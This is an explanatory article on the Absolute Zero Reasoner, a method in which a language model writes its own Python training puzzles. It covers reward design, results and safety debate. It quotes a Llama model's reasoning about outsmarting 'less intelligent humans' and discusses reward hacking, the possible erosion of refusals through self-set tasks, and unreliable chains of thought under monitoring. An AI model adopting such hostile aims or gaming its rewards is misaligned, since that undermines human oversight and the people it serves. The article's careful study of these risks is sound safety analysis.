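# Safety concerns about the Absolute Zero Reasoner, an AI system that sets its own training problems

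## How does the Absolute Zero Reasoner teach itself?

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) is a method for training a language model on problems that the model writes itself, without a supplied problem set. Researchers at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Penn State University published it in May 2025. The same model acts as the proposer, which writes small programming puzzles, and the solver, which tries to answer them. A Python interpreter, called the code executor, works out the correct answers and checks the solver's answers. The model learns from its results in both roles.

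AZR drew attention for its test scores, but it also raised safety questions, partly because the researchers had seen a few alarming passages in one model's reasoning, which they named the "uh-oh moment". AZR's design raises another question because its sequence of training problems, or curriculum, does not exist until training is under way. In ordinary training, people choose the curriculum and could in principle read all of it beforehand. How much this difference matters depends on mechanical details, such as which problems the software throws out and which earn a reward.

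### Pretraining, checkable rewards and self-play

AZR always starts from an existing model. In pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous amount of text and code, most of it written by people, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (billions of numbers) to make it better at predicting the next fragment of text. The result is a base model, which can already write Python and do some arithmetic but has not been trained to act as an assistant.

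In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a procedure scores it with a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make well-rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running the code. Researchers call training with such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) described it as the leading method for improving reasoning in language models.

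But it still needs people to collect questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid this, arguing that good human-made examples are scarce and that a model that one day surpassed human intelligence might have little to learn from tasks people set.

One way around the shortage is self-play, in which the model learns from tasks or opponents that it supplies itself. The famous example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules and started it from random play. It then played against itself on some 5,000 specialised chips, with the result of each game as its only reward. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within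 a day.

In chess, the rules determine what a problem looks like. Machines that also make up their own questions have a longer history, much of it in the work of computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022), a paper from his group, dates the group's first such system to 1990. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a later one, from 1997 to 2002, in which two modules proposed experiments in the form of small programs and bet on the outcomes. The loser of each bet gave reward to the winner, so each module gained from experiments whose outcomes the other predicted wrongly.

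PowerPlay is stricter than AZR about new tasks. It accepts one only together with a change to the solver, and only after showing that the old solver fails the task while the new one solves it along with everything learned before. AZR applies PowerPlay's idea of a self-made curriculum to a language model writing Python, but it has no equivalent of PowerPlay's test for forgetting.

### One program, three kinds of problem

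The unit of AZR's curriculum is a triplet: a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Take this function:

```python
def f(numbers):
    odd = [n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1]
    return sum(odd) * len(numbers)
```

Given the list [3, 4, 5], the function keeps 3 and 5, adds them to get 8, multiplies 8 by the length of the list, which is 3, and returns 24. The triplet consists of the function, the input [3, 4, 5] and the output 24. AZR turns the triplet into a problem by hiding one of these three parts from the solver.

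In a deduction task, the solver sees the function and the input [3, 4, 5] and has to predict the output, 24, by tracing the code line by line.

In an abduction task, the solver sees the function and the output 24 and has to find an input that produces that output. The original list works, but so does [5, 7], since 12 times 2 is also 24. The executor therefore runs the function on the solver's answer and checks whether the output matches, even if the input differs from the proposer's. The model tends to solve abduction tasks with a lot of trial and error, testing one candidate after another in its written reasoning.

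In an induction task, the solver is not shown the program. The proposer takes an existing program, writes a set of new inputs for it (ten in the researchers' printed example) and adds a short message to the solver. The executor computes the outputs. The solver then sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, say [3, 4, 5] → 24, [7] → 7, [2] → 0, [1, 1] → 4 and [1, 2, 3] → 12, and has to write a function that also produces the right outputs for the hidden pairs, such as [9, 2] → 18. Without the hidden pairs, a solver could pass by writing a chain of "if" statements that returned the five visible answers.

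The researchers put no constraint on what the message contains, and the proposer can also leave hints in its programs, which often included explanatory comments. When the researchers removed the comments, hoping to make the problems harder, performance dropped significantly. One explanation they offered is that the comments had passed information from the proposer to the solver, making some otherwise impossible problems solvable.

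Python makes this arrangement possible because running the code gives the correct answer. Neither a person nor a second model has to check that the function above returns 24.

### One training step

The software keeps past problems in a buffer. The buffer starts with a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged. The base model then writes more triplets until there are 256, without learning during this stage. The researchers say the base model could have started with no triplets at all.

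Each training step then starts with the software drawing past examples from the buffer. For deduction and abduction, it picks six past triplets at random and pastes them into the proposer's prompt, with an instruction to write something different. For induction, it picks one past program. When the team used a fixed prompt without these examples, the model trained from Qwen2.5-7B (a base model with seven billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba) averaged about five points lower in maths.

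The proposer responds with a program and an input. The executor then runs the program to find the output, which the proposer does not supply. If Python raises an error or the function returns nothing, the software discards the proposal.

The software also rejects programs that use certain packages. The published list has fifteen entries, including `subprocess`, `threading`, `os.environ`, `random` and `datetime`. Some entries might damage the machine, while others would make an answer unrepeatable. The list is a crude security measure. The paper's text gives `shutil`, a module for copying and deleting files, as an example of a restricted package, but it is not on the list. The researchers recommended outside code-running services to anyone who wanted safer execution.

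To pass, a program must also give the same output twice. A deterministic program gives the same output no matter how many times it runs, but the team checked only two runs to save computing time. This catches most uses of randomness, but a function that returned a different result one time in a hundred would still pass about 98 times out of 100.

Every triplet that passes the checks goes into the buffer, whatever reward it earns. A puzzle that the solver gets right every time earns the proposer no reward, but it can still appear among the six examples in a later prompt or fill a gap when a later batch has too few valid proposals. The checks establish that a program runs, avoids some named packages and gives the same result each time, but they don't cover what the program is about or whether anyone would want a model to practise on it.

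Next the solver works through 64 problems of each task type, writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before each answer. It earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward, which the researchers call the learnability reward, needs an estimate of how hard each new problem is, and for that the solver makes eight attempts at it. Write s for the share of attempts that succeed:

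- if s is 0 or 1, the proposer's reward is 0;
- otherwise, the proposer's reward is 1 − s.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a problem that the solver solves in 2 of 8 attempts, and 0.875 for one it solves in 1 of 8. The proposer receives no reward if the solver succeeds in none or all 8 of its attempts. Both the proposer and the solver receive a negative reward for a response in the wrong format.

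The step ends with the update. Raw rewards aren't comparable across roles and task types, since solving a deduction problem may be easier than proposing a good induction problem. The algorithm therefore sorts the rewards into six groups (two roles times three task types), subtracts each group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the rewards for deduction proposals in a batch average 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A proposal that received 0.875 then counts as +1.9, and the update makes similar proposals more likely. A proposal that received 0.125 counts as −1.1, and similar proposals become less likely. The proposer and solver share parameters, so every update to one role also changes the other.

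The researchers left out the KL penalty, a common part of training that grows as the model's behaviour drifts away from that of the starting model. Nothing else in AZR's objective explicitly holds the model near its starting point. Even so, Chae and colleagues found that about 46% of the parameters in the published 7B coder model were unchanged from its base. Among the models they compared, AZR's training changed more parameters than reinforcement learning on human-made problems did, but fewer than direct training on example answers.

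The team set its runs at 500 steps. Training a 7B model took around 60 hours on four A800 graphics processors, according to Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero*, a write-up of a small replication.

### How hard is the ideal problem?

Taken literally, the formula for the proposer's reward favours problems that the solver almost never solves, though the paper describes the favoured problems as being of "moderate difficulty". A problem earns the highest reward when the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, and only 0.5 when it succeeds in half of them.

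The description is still partly right, because a problem that the solver almost never solves will usually go unsolved in all eight attempts, and then the proposer gets no reward. Let p be the solver's true chance of success on any one attempt. The average value of 1 − s is 1 − p. But with probability (1 − p)⁸ all eight attempts fail, and the proposer gets 0 instead of the 1 that the formula 1 − s would give. The expected reward is therefore (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

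| Solver's true chance of success | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The proposer's average reward is highest when the solver gets a problem right about 26% of the time. A proposer that learned to exploit this reward perfectly would therefore aim for problems of that difficulty, which is harder than most people would call moderate but far from impossible. The figure depends on the number of attempts. With 80 attempts instead of eight, near-impossible problems would earn a much higher average reward, because the solver would be more likely to succeed at least once.

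*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), in which a model inserts and repairs software bugs, reports a similar peak, near 20%, for its own problem-setting reward with eight attempts. It also argues that a sufficiently intelligent problem-setter can collect its reward while the solver learns nothing useful. In chess or Go, enough self-play should explore the game thoroughly because the rules define winning, but a problem-setter has more freedom.

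Some earlier research suggests that reinforcement learning gets its strongest signal from problems solved about half the time, an easier target than AZR's. Chae and colleagues tested this on AZR by replacing the proposer's reward with one that peaks at a solve rate of exactly 50%, and final accuracy on their validation problems fell by 2%. This is a small effect in a single framework, so I would not rely on it heavily, but it suggests that the precise shape of the reward matters less than one might think. Consistent with this, the AZR team found that leaving the proposer untrained reduced performance only slightly.

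The problems AZR sets itself get harder during training. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction problems from different points in training and had two models, the trained 7B coder and its untrained base, answer each one eight times. Answers to later problems were longer and less often correct. The AZR team also saw the programs become more complex and varied, although the reward includes no term for either. When they added bonuses for variety, they saw no significant difference in performance.

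Later work has kept the general idea but changed the measurement. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes one minus the solve rate as a common difficulty reward, and proposes rewarding the proposer based on how a problem changes the solver instead. A low solve rate shows that a problem is hard, but this is only indirect evidence that the solver will learn from it. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) borrows AZR's induction tasks and aims to reduce computation by replacing the repeated attempts with a probe, a small predictor that estimates difficulty in one pass.

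### What "zero data" leaves in human hands

*Absolute Zero* has "Zero Data" in its subtitle, and its original abstract described training without any external data. The abstract in the 2025 NeurIPS conference listing narrowed this to no "external human or distillation data", where distillation means training one model on another's output. The narrower wording is more accurate, but it still describes only the reinforcement learning stage.

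The pretrained model is the largest exception, since it was trained on text that people wrote. The researchers also wrote the prompts, in which they ask the proposer for a puzzle that demands "deep algorithmic reasoning" and describe it as an I.Q. test for a "test subject". They chose the three task types, the reward formula, and the executor with its list of forbidden packages.

Some of these choices affected the scores. The model trained from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3 across the team's benchmarks with deduction as the only task type, compared with 46.8 with all three. The choice of first problems mattered less. When the team filled the buffer with problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, coding scores rose faster at the start but levelled off at about the same point, while maths scores ended up lower. The model chose which problems to practise on, but only within the types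 that people had defined.

Chae and colleagues tested how much of the AZR models' final ability was already in their base models. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The AZR models scored higher than their base models with few attempts and lower with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if training mostly made the model quicker to find answers that it could already reach with enough tries.

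They also give a formal argument that AZR cannot produce solutions to which the base model assigns zero probability. This rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability. The pass@k curves are better evidence, though they cover only 3B and 7B models. The curves also bear on descriptions of AZR as learning from scratch, an impression created by its trivial first program. AZR starts with a model that can already program, unlike AlphaZero, which began with random moves.

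### The 2025 results

The AZR team scored its models on nine public benchmarks, three in coding and six in mathematics, then averaged the two subject averages. The models had practised only on their own triplets. The "coder" models below are versions of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on code, and Llama-3.1-8B is a model from Meta.

| Starting model | Before AZR | After AZR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
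| Qwen2.5-3B coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7B coder model's result brought the paper wide attention. Its nearest rival of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the 7B coder's improvement was in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though it had trained on Python puzzles. By comparison, Zhao and colleagues reported that models other groups had trained on human-curated coding problems improved in maths by only 0.65 points on average.

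The 1.8-point lead over the rival could easily be the result of a handful of questions, because some of the benchmarks are tiny. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination has 30 questions a year, so the 7B coder's rise from 6.7 to 20.0 on the 2024 edition amounts to four more correct answers, and the evaluation recorded only one answer per question. The 10.2-point gain over the starting model is much harder to attribute to luck. The ordinary 7B model, without the extra code training, also improved, from 39.8 to 46.8, but it remained behind the rival, and its score on one coding benchmark fell slightly.

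Zhao and colleagues pointed out that the gains grew with model size. They found this encouraging, but it is also part of why the method worries people who expect much larger models to use it. However, the pattern was observed in only three sizes of model from one family.

While Wingard and two teammates were working on their replication, other researchers reported that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are spurious, meaning unrelated to whether the answers are right. Some of a Qwen model's gain might therefore have little to do with the quality of the problems or the checking.

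The replication doesn't settle this. The team trained a 3B Qwen model for 200 epochs on one narrow kind of arithmetic problem, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points. But the proposer didn't format its problems correctly until around step 180, and whenever it failed, the software substituted problems the team had generated beforehand. So for most of the run, the solver wasn't learning from a self-made curriculum. Accuracy dropped once the proposer got the format right, though Wingard suspected that the drop was temporary and that accuracy would have recovered in a longer run.

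Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in the AZR paper from outside the Qwen family, so its result is more informative than the small gain suggests. AZR raised its score by 3.2 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning on 8,500 human-collected maths problems raised it by 4.5.

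## What worrying reasoning did the researchers report, and what does it show?

Llama-3.1-8B was also the only model whose reasoning alarmed the researchers. Zhao and colleagues wrote that under AZR training it "occasionally produces concerning chains of thought", which they called the "uh-oh moment". They printed one three-sentence example, which the model produced at step 132 of a run planned for 500 steps.

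The passage opens with a call to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" whose output is extremely hard to work out from its input. The function should keep "machine learning models such as Snippi guessing and your peers puzzling". The line most people quote comes next and is about outsmarting "all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The passage ends with "This is for the brains behind the future."

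### How much the researchers reported

The researchers raised the matter in four places. In the introduction, they listed it among their findings under the heading "Safety alarms ringing". In the results, they called the Llama model's passages "unusual and potentially concerning" and encouraged others to investigate. In the discussion, they said they were surprised to see "several instances" of such reasoning. The caption of the printed example describes the reasoning as "unexpected and potentially unsafe".

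The researchers didn't report how many alarming responses they found, how often these occurred, how many responses they read, or whether they searched the output of their five Qwen models in the same way. Under the training settings, each step includes 64 proposals for each of the three task types, so the Llama model had written about 25,000 proposals by step 132. If the researchers had found five alarming proposals, the rate would be about one in 5,000 if they had read them all, but one in 100 if they had read only 500.

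We would expect a few strange passages in a training run of this size. The software picks each fragment of the model's text at random, in proportion to the probability the model gives it. Many chatbot services exclude unlikely fragments, but the team didn't. A passage that the model would write once in several thousand attempts therefore had many chances to appear.

The quotation in the results section leaves out the first of the three sentences, which is about designing a Python function. The omission matters a lot because, with that sentence included, "The aim is to outsmart" looks like the aim of a puzzle rather than a statement of the model's own goal.

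The researchers reported no harmful action accompanying the worrying reasoning. This offers limited reassurance, because a model proposing problems can do little except submit a program and an input. The printed example also omits any function the model wrote after the reasoning and the reward that function earned.

### What the prompt asked for and what the model added

The example doesn't include the prompt either, so the model's role has to be inferred from the content. The passage almost certainly came from the proposer. AZR's solver sometimes writes functions too, but only to reproduce what an existing program does, so it has no reason to make them difficult.

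The researchers printed their prompt templates elsewhere in the paper. In the deduction template, they ask for a Python snippet "that demands deep algorithmic reasoning to deduce the output from the input". The last seven words also appear in the Llama passage, so the deduction prompt is the most likely source. The abduction prompt is also possible, because the researchers seem to have swapped the two prompts' difficulty criteria by mistake. The abduction prompt opens with a request for a puzzle about finding an input, but its grading criteria include the difficulty of predicting the output.

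| | Deduction prompt | The model's passage |
|---|---|---|
| The program | "new and unique" | "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" |
| Difficulty | needs "deep algorithmic reasoning" | "extremely difficult" |
| Who will face it | a "test subject" | "machine learning models such as Snippi", "your peers", "less intelligent humans" |
| Purpose | "an I.Q. test" | to "outsmart" all of them, "for the brains behind the future" |

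The first two rows are close paraphrase. In the prompt, the researchers list difficulty as a grading criterion and suggest ways to achieve it, such as recursion, graphs and complex control flow. They also tell the model to begin with a plan that identifies how its program will be challenging. The passage is such a plan, though it has very little detail.

The deduction and abduction prompts set no upper limit on difficulty. Only in the induction prompt did the researchers add that the problem should be "not impossible" for the test subject. For deduction and abduction, the limit comes from the learnability reward, which is zero for a problem that the solver never solves. A proposer that writes problems to defeat the solver most of the time is therefore doing what people asked of it, and "outsmart" fairly describes that job.

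The model's first addition was to specify the opponents. The template's "test subject" could mean a person or a program, and the model included both. That isn't a large step, since I.Q. tests are usually given to people. But nothing in the template explains why the model called the humans less intelligent or used the phrase "brains behind the future".

But the template is only part of what the model read. Each deduction or abduction prompt also includes six past programs from the buffer, with their comments. The software removes comments only from programs written before training starts. "Snippi" may be a garbled form of "snippet", a word the researchers use throughout the prompt. Both "Snippi" and the talk of competing machines may also have come from comments in the six programs, which anyone with the full prompt could quickly check.

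### The case for role-play

A less worrying interpretation is that a weak model, told to set a very difficult puzzle, wrote the way people write about such puzzles. Readers quickly reached this view. In a May 2025 thread titled *Absolute Zero Reasoner* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a commenter called CGamesPlay insisted that the talk of keeping machine learning models guessing had to come from the prompt. Another, eru, attributed it to the pretraining data, noting that many people online write about obfuscated code, which is code made deliberately hard to read.

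CGamesPlay overstated the case, because the template does not mention machine learning models. The two explanations are more convincing together. The prompt supplied a contest between a puzzle-setter and a test subject, and the pretraining text supplied the style of lines like "This is for the brains behind the future", which could appear on the cover of a puzzle book.

The grammar also fits this reading. The passage never uses "I" or "we". It begins with the command "Design" and refers to "your peers", as if addressing someone else. A base model is trained to continue documents, and this document consists of instructions followed by a marker that opens the assistant's reasoning. A livelier version of the instructions would be an ordinary continuation. On this reading, "the aim" means the aim of the exercise, as it would on an exam paper. Grammar is weak evidence about what happens inside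 a neural network, but the alarming reading relies on the same few words.

Llama's other published reasoning gives more grounds for caution. In the paragraph that reports the uh-oh moment, Zhao and colleagues also praised the model for "clear state-tracking behavior", meaning that it keeps track of each variable's value as it traces a program. Their example is a function that checks whether a string starts with "code". The input is "cookie", which starts with "cook", so the function returns False.

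The model's reasoning is incoherent. The model gave one variable the value "codecandide", a word that appears nowhere in the program. It took the first four letters of "cookie" to be "code" and concluded that the check succeeded. It then wrote that the program outputs True but that False comes out "in main", and gave False as its answer. That is correct, but the function can only return True or False, so a guess would be right half the time. CGamesPlay suspected that the model had seen the answer, because the printed example lists it above the model's response. The researchers may have added it there for readers.

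Either way, the reasoning doesn't support the answer. AZR's solver reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a lucky answer after nonsense gets the same reward as a carefully reasoned one. If the model's account of the first four letters of "cookie" is this unreliable, there is little reason to treat its account of "the aim" as sincere. Llama was also the weakest model in the study at mathematics, averaging 3.4 out of 100 before training and 6.8 afterwards. One of the Qwen examples oddly switches into Chinese halfway through an English explanation of a loop, and nobody interpreted that as sinister.

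Two other proposals in the paper aim for difficulty without insulting anyone. In one, the model restates the requirements for a deduction task, including that the function should be deterministic and that a "subject" will deduce the output. In the other, it says that "we need an intelligent problem" and plans an exercise about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list. These examples show that the same kind of request can produce a plan without contempt, but they can't establish how often the contempt occurs, because the researchers chose them.

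AZR's proposers didn't always act like opponents, either. The researchers found that some proposed programs gave away the answer in global variables (values defined outside the function). A proposer trying to outsmart the solver would have no reason to leave the answer in plain sight. These leaks look more like mistakes by a model that has learned the form of a hard puzzle but has no settled goal of defeating the solver. The researchers didn't say which models produced the leaks, so the Llama model may not have been one of them.

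### The case for alarm

The opposite reading rests on details that the prompt doesn't explain. Nobody told the model that humans were its opponents or that they ranked below machines. The model added both ideas while being trained with a reward that rises as the solver fails. A person who worries about AI systems pursuing their own goals could reasonably see this as an early, clumsy version of the problem, since the model was rewarded for beating an opponent and then wrote about beating people.

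A Chinese-language blog post about the paper, *「Reasoning, RLVR」论文*, gives the strongest version of this interpretation. Its author took the passage as an explicit goal of defeating humans and a sign of power-seeking, and read the phrase "less intelligent" as giving human welfare less weight. The author expected such tendencies to grow with the model's abilities unless human feedback corrected them, and noted that this would mean giving up the idea of training without human data.

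The author quoted only the last two sentences of the passage, though. The omitted first sentence gives a much smaller goal, which is to write a Python function that people and programs can't easily predict. The passage also lists "intelligent machines" among those to be outsmarted. The most immediate of these is AZR's own model, since it both proposes and solves the problems, so the passage fits poorly with a reading of machines against humanity.

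The worry about growth is harder to dismiss, because AZR's training process could reinforce a bad attitude. The training algorithm gives each response a single score and applies it to every part of the text, including the reasoning. If the function that followed the passage earned an above-average reward, the update would have made the whole response slightly more likely, including the phrase "less intelligent humans". If the function failed the checks, the same words would have become less likely. The researchers didn't report which happened.

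For contempt to spread this way, proposals that contain it would have to score better on average than the rest. This could happen if calling for an "absolutely ludicrous" function led the model to write harder puzzles. The insult could then be reinforced too, even if it contributed nothing. The reward does not penalize it, and the training has no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. But the solver might fail all eight attempts at a truly ludicrous function, in which case the proposal would earn nothing.

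The text of the reasoning has no other obvious way to persist, because the buffer stores triplets but not the reasoning that preceded them. The boast would reach the solver, or appear among later proposers' examples, only if the model repeated it in a code comment.

Some of the researchers' measurements partly fit the adversarial picture. They described the two roles' relationship as "mildly adversarial", because when one role's reward rose, the other's often fell. They also scored how hard the proposed programs were to follow, compared with the solver's own programs for the same function. The proposed programs scored 0.27 higher on average, and the researchers concluded that the proposer often makes code "appear more convoluted", an adjective the Llama model also used. But the proposer was prompted to write complex code, and the solver has no incentive to add complexity. The researchers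 also stressed that the proposer loses its reward when a task is unsolvable, which keeps the arrangement largely cooperative.

A participant in *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum that regularly discusses AI risk, made a more detailed argument. It drew on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained to write insecure code may start to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as advocating murder. The participant imagined the proposer discovering problems that are hard only because the solver is reluctant to solve them, such as problems that involve hacking or whose wording suggests that the answer will help someone do harm. The solver would often refuse, so these problems would count as difficult and the proposer would be rewarded for them. The solver would get more reward by overcoming its reluctance, and this weaker reluctance to do harm would then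 carry over to everything else it does.

The argument identifies a gap in the learnability reward, which is the same whether the solver is unable or unwilling to answer. But the argument fits the Llama run poorly. A base model has had no assistant training in refusing requests, so it has few scruples to lose. AZR's puzzles also offer little opportunity for distasteful content, since the prompt rules out reading files or using the network. Such content would have to appear in comments, the wording of strings or the messages that accompany induction tasks. The scenario is more plausible for a model that starts with assistant training and sets itself a wider range of tasks. The uh-oh passage isn't an example of it, because a confusing function isn't distasteful.

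Another participant in the thread agreed that the method was bad for a model's alignment but denied that the model's control over its own training was the cause. They thought the damage came from learning from a reward signal instead of from human data, so all reinforcement learning would have the same problem. If so, Llama might have produced similar passages after training on problems that people wrote.

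The security blog *Quick Cyber Thoughts* called the passage "a bit concerning" because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its result, a problem its author considered worse in a system that teaches itself. This is a fair point about monitoring, but the same uncertainty makes the passage's hostile wording poor evidence that the underlying process was hostile.

The biggest problem with the alarming reading is that only one model, Llama, showed the behaviour. The researchers used the same settings in every run, so the five Qwen models had the same reward for difficulty, and most of them improved far more from the training. If that reward were enough to produce hostile aims, they would be more likely to appear in the 14B models than in the much weaker Llama. The researchers reported none in the 14B models. Nobody has described a systematic search, so some could have been missed,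 but a quirk of the Llama model is still a better explanation than the reward alone. On the published evidence, role-play is a much more likely explanation than hostile aims.

### Experiments that would decide between them

The most useful experiment would be to give the Llama model the same prompt, with the same six example programs, before any AZR training. If the untrained model wrote about outsmarting humans just as often, training didn't create the tendency. AZR may already have produced a small sample of the untrained model's responses, because that model writes the first 256 triplets from the same proposer prompts.

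That sample is too small to settle the matter alone. Finding no cases in 256 responses would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 1.2% (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of responses). If cases occurred once in 5,000 responses, a researcher would need about 15,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Generating that many would be a modest job, since the training run produced as many proposals in about 80 steps.

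Researchers could test how much the prompt's wording contributed to the contempt by replacing the "I.Q. test" and the "test subject" with a practice exercise for a student, while keeping the demand for difficulty. If the contempt disappeared, the original framing probably caused it, but if it persisted, the role-play explanation would be much less convincing.

Counting such passages in the output of copies of the model saved at different points in training would show whether they became more common. An increase would support the alarming reading, especially if proposals with hostile reasoning also earned higher rewards than other proposals, while a flat count would suggest that the passages were background noise from pretraining.

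Even a rising count wouldn't identify the cause, so the experiment needs comparison models. One is the Llama model that Zhao and colleagues used as a baseline, which was trained on human-collected maths problems. It started from the same base model and was never rewarded for setting difficult tasks. The other would be a Llama run in which only the solver learns, as in an experiment the team ran with a Qwen model. If hostile passages became more common only when the proposer learned too, the reward for difficulty would be the most likely cause.

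The last experiment would test the model on tasks other than puzzles. Researchers could ask the trained and untrained models for advice, have them describe people of differing abilities, or have them play games that reward deceiving a human partner. If the trained model boasts only when it sets puzzles, it has learned a style of writing. But if it also disparaged or deceived people in these other settings more often than the untrained model, the passage would begin to suggest a broader problem.

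Chae and colleagues and Wingard reran AZR only on Qwen models, so we can't use their work to answer these questions, though Wingard listed trying a model from another family as a next step. But Zhao and colleagues said they were releasing their code, models and logs. If the logs include the text of the Llama run, searching them for "humans" and "outsmart" would be an easy first step.

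## What did the January 2026 coverage say, and where did the warnings come from?

AZR's creators, Zhao and colleagues, were the first to warn about it, eight months before the press coverage. In their May 2025 paper, they listed safety as a limitation because they hadn't worked out how to manage a system made of self-improving parts. They wrote that their approach reduces the need for people to prepare tasks but "still necessitates oversight".

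LessWrong user alapmi started the thread *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM* on 11 May, quoting the "uh-oh" passage and the remark about oversight. alapmi asked whether existing safety proposals could handle a model that sets its own tasks. Another user posted a link to the paper the next day. The two posts drew 16 and 4 comments, a small discussion among people who already followed the subject.

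Shao, Ren and colleagues reported the first safety tests of AZR models in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (September 2025). They compared four Qwen models before and after AZR training, and all four responded less safely afterwards. Zhao and colleagues presented AZR at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later that year.

The technology magazine WIRED published its article on 7 January 2026. Two days later, an excerpt appeared on Slashdot, a site where readers discuss technology news, and drew 82 comments. The safety tests had been public for more than three months by then, but the most popular objections on Slashdot were about whether the method could work.

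### What WIRED reported

The excerpt in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Learn By Asking Themselves Questions* describes the method briefly and accurately. WIRED reported that AZR significantly improved the coding and reasoning skills of the 7B and 14B Qwen models.

The excerpt leaves out the Llama model and its "uh-oh moment," so anyone who read only the Slashdot summary would have had no reason to discuss the strange reasoning that had worried readers in May.

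WIRED did report that AZR is limited to problems that are easy to check, such as those in maths and coding. It suggested the method might later extend to agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, such as browsing the web or doing office chores. This might involve having the model judge whether an agent's actions were correct.

Zhao and colleagues had already named the web, scientific experiments and even the real world as possible future training environments. But using a language model as the judge would give up one of the advantages they claimed for AZR. They had argued that feedback from a real environment helps to avoid reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores from a flawed scoring model instead of doing the task well. Python returns the same output however persuasively the solver argues for another answer, but a language model judging whether an agent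 has booked the right flight could be persuaded to give the wrong verdict, or could share the agent's misunderstanding.

WIRED raised the possibility that the approach could in theory take models beyond human teaching, and quoted Zilong Zheng, a BIGAI researcher who worked on AZR, as saying, "Once we have that it's kind of a way to reach superintelligence." Zheng was talking about something the team didn't yet have. The cuts in the excerpt make it hard to tell whether "that" meant learning beyond human teaching in general or a version of AZR that could handle agentic tasks.

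LessWrong users had argued about the same possibility in May. One thought AZR might bootstrap itself to superintelligence and asked why it couldn't become arbitrarily intelligent. Another cited research suggesting that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't take a model beyond what its base model can do in about 400 attempts. A third pointed to an NVIDIA paper with the opposite result. A fourth replied that NVIDIA's starting model was a poor test because it had already been trained on another model's reasoning.

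*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* makes a simpler objection. A person who could learn only by typing programs into a Python interpreter could master every detail of Python, but would never discover the knowledge in real software projects that doesn't follow from the rules of the language. A pretrained model starts with far more knowledge than this person, but AZR's training still gives it no new information about the world outside Python. The objection is strong against AZR as it exists and weaker against a version connected to the web, which could find new information but would no longer have an easy way to check its answers.

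### Two systems with broader tasks

Other groups had already built self-play systems with broader tasks than AZR's short puzzles. The two examples here differ most in how they decide whether an answer is right.

In *Agent0*, Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with two copies of the same base model. One, the curriculum agent, writes problems, and the other learns to solve them. Unlike AZR's proposer and solver, the copies don't share parameters during training. The solver can write and run Python, and the curriculum agent earns extra reward for problems that lead the solver to run code, up to four runs.

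The interpreter helps the solver calculate, but it can't tell whether the solver has understood the question. No answer key exists either. The solver therefore attempts each problem ten times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. The curriculum agent's main reward depends on the share of attempts, p, that give this answer:

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

It is highest, at 1, when exactly half the attempts agree.

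Suppose a problem's true answer is 15, but six attempts give 12 and four give 15. The software treats the majority answer as correct, so it marks the six wrong attempts as right and the four right ones as wrong, and training makes the mistake more likely. The curriculum agent receives a reward of 0.8 before the other terms. The problem also passes the filter for training problems, which keeps problems on which 30% to 80% of attempts agree. The filter is meant to find problems at the edge of the solver's ability, where a majority vote is least trustworthy.

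Xia and colleagues recognised this danger and made the solver learn less from problems with low agreement. When they removed this adjustment, along with a related change to the update rule, the 8B model's maths average fell from 58.2 to 56.2, still above the untrained model's 49.2. These benchmarks have known answers, so the majority votes must have been right often enough to help overall. But the average can rise even if the solver becomes more confident in particular errors.

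They also trained the same 8B model with AZR, which raised its maths average only to 52.6. The untrained model scored slightly higher, at 53.2, with only a code interpreter added. On a 4B model, AZR scored higher than the interpreter alone, by 46.4 to 44.2. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, so these results may understate what AZR can do, but they are modest for a possible route to superintelligence.

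Xia and colleagues confined the code to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do. They also recommended continuously monitoring future systems to make sure self-made curricula lead to safe and intended behaviour.

The second system, Self-play SWE-RL, comes from Meta, the University of Illinois and Carnegie Mellon University. Its model practises on real software projects instead of puzzles. In one role, it explores a project, works out how to run its tests, plants a bug, and weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. In the other role, it sees what was removed from the tests and has to repair the code.

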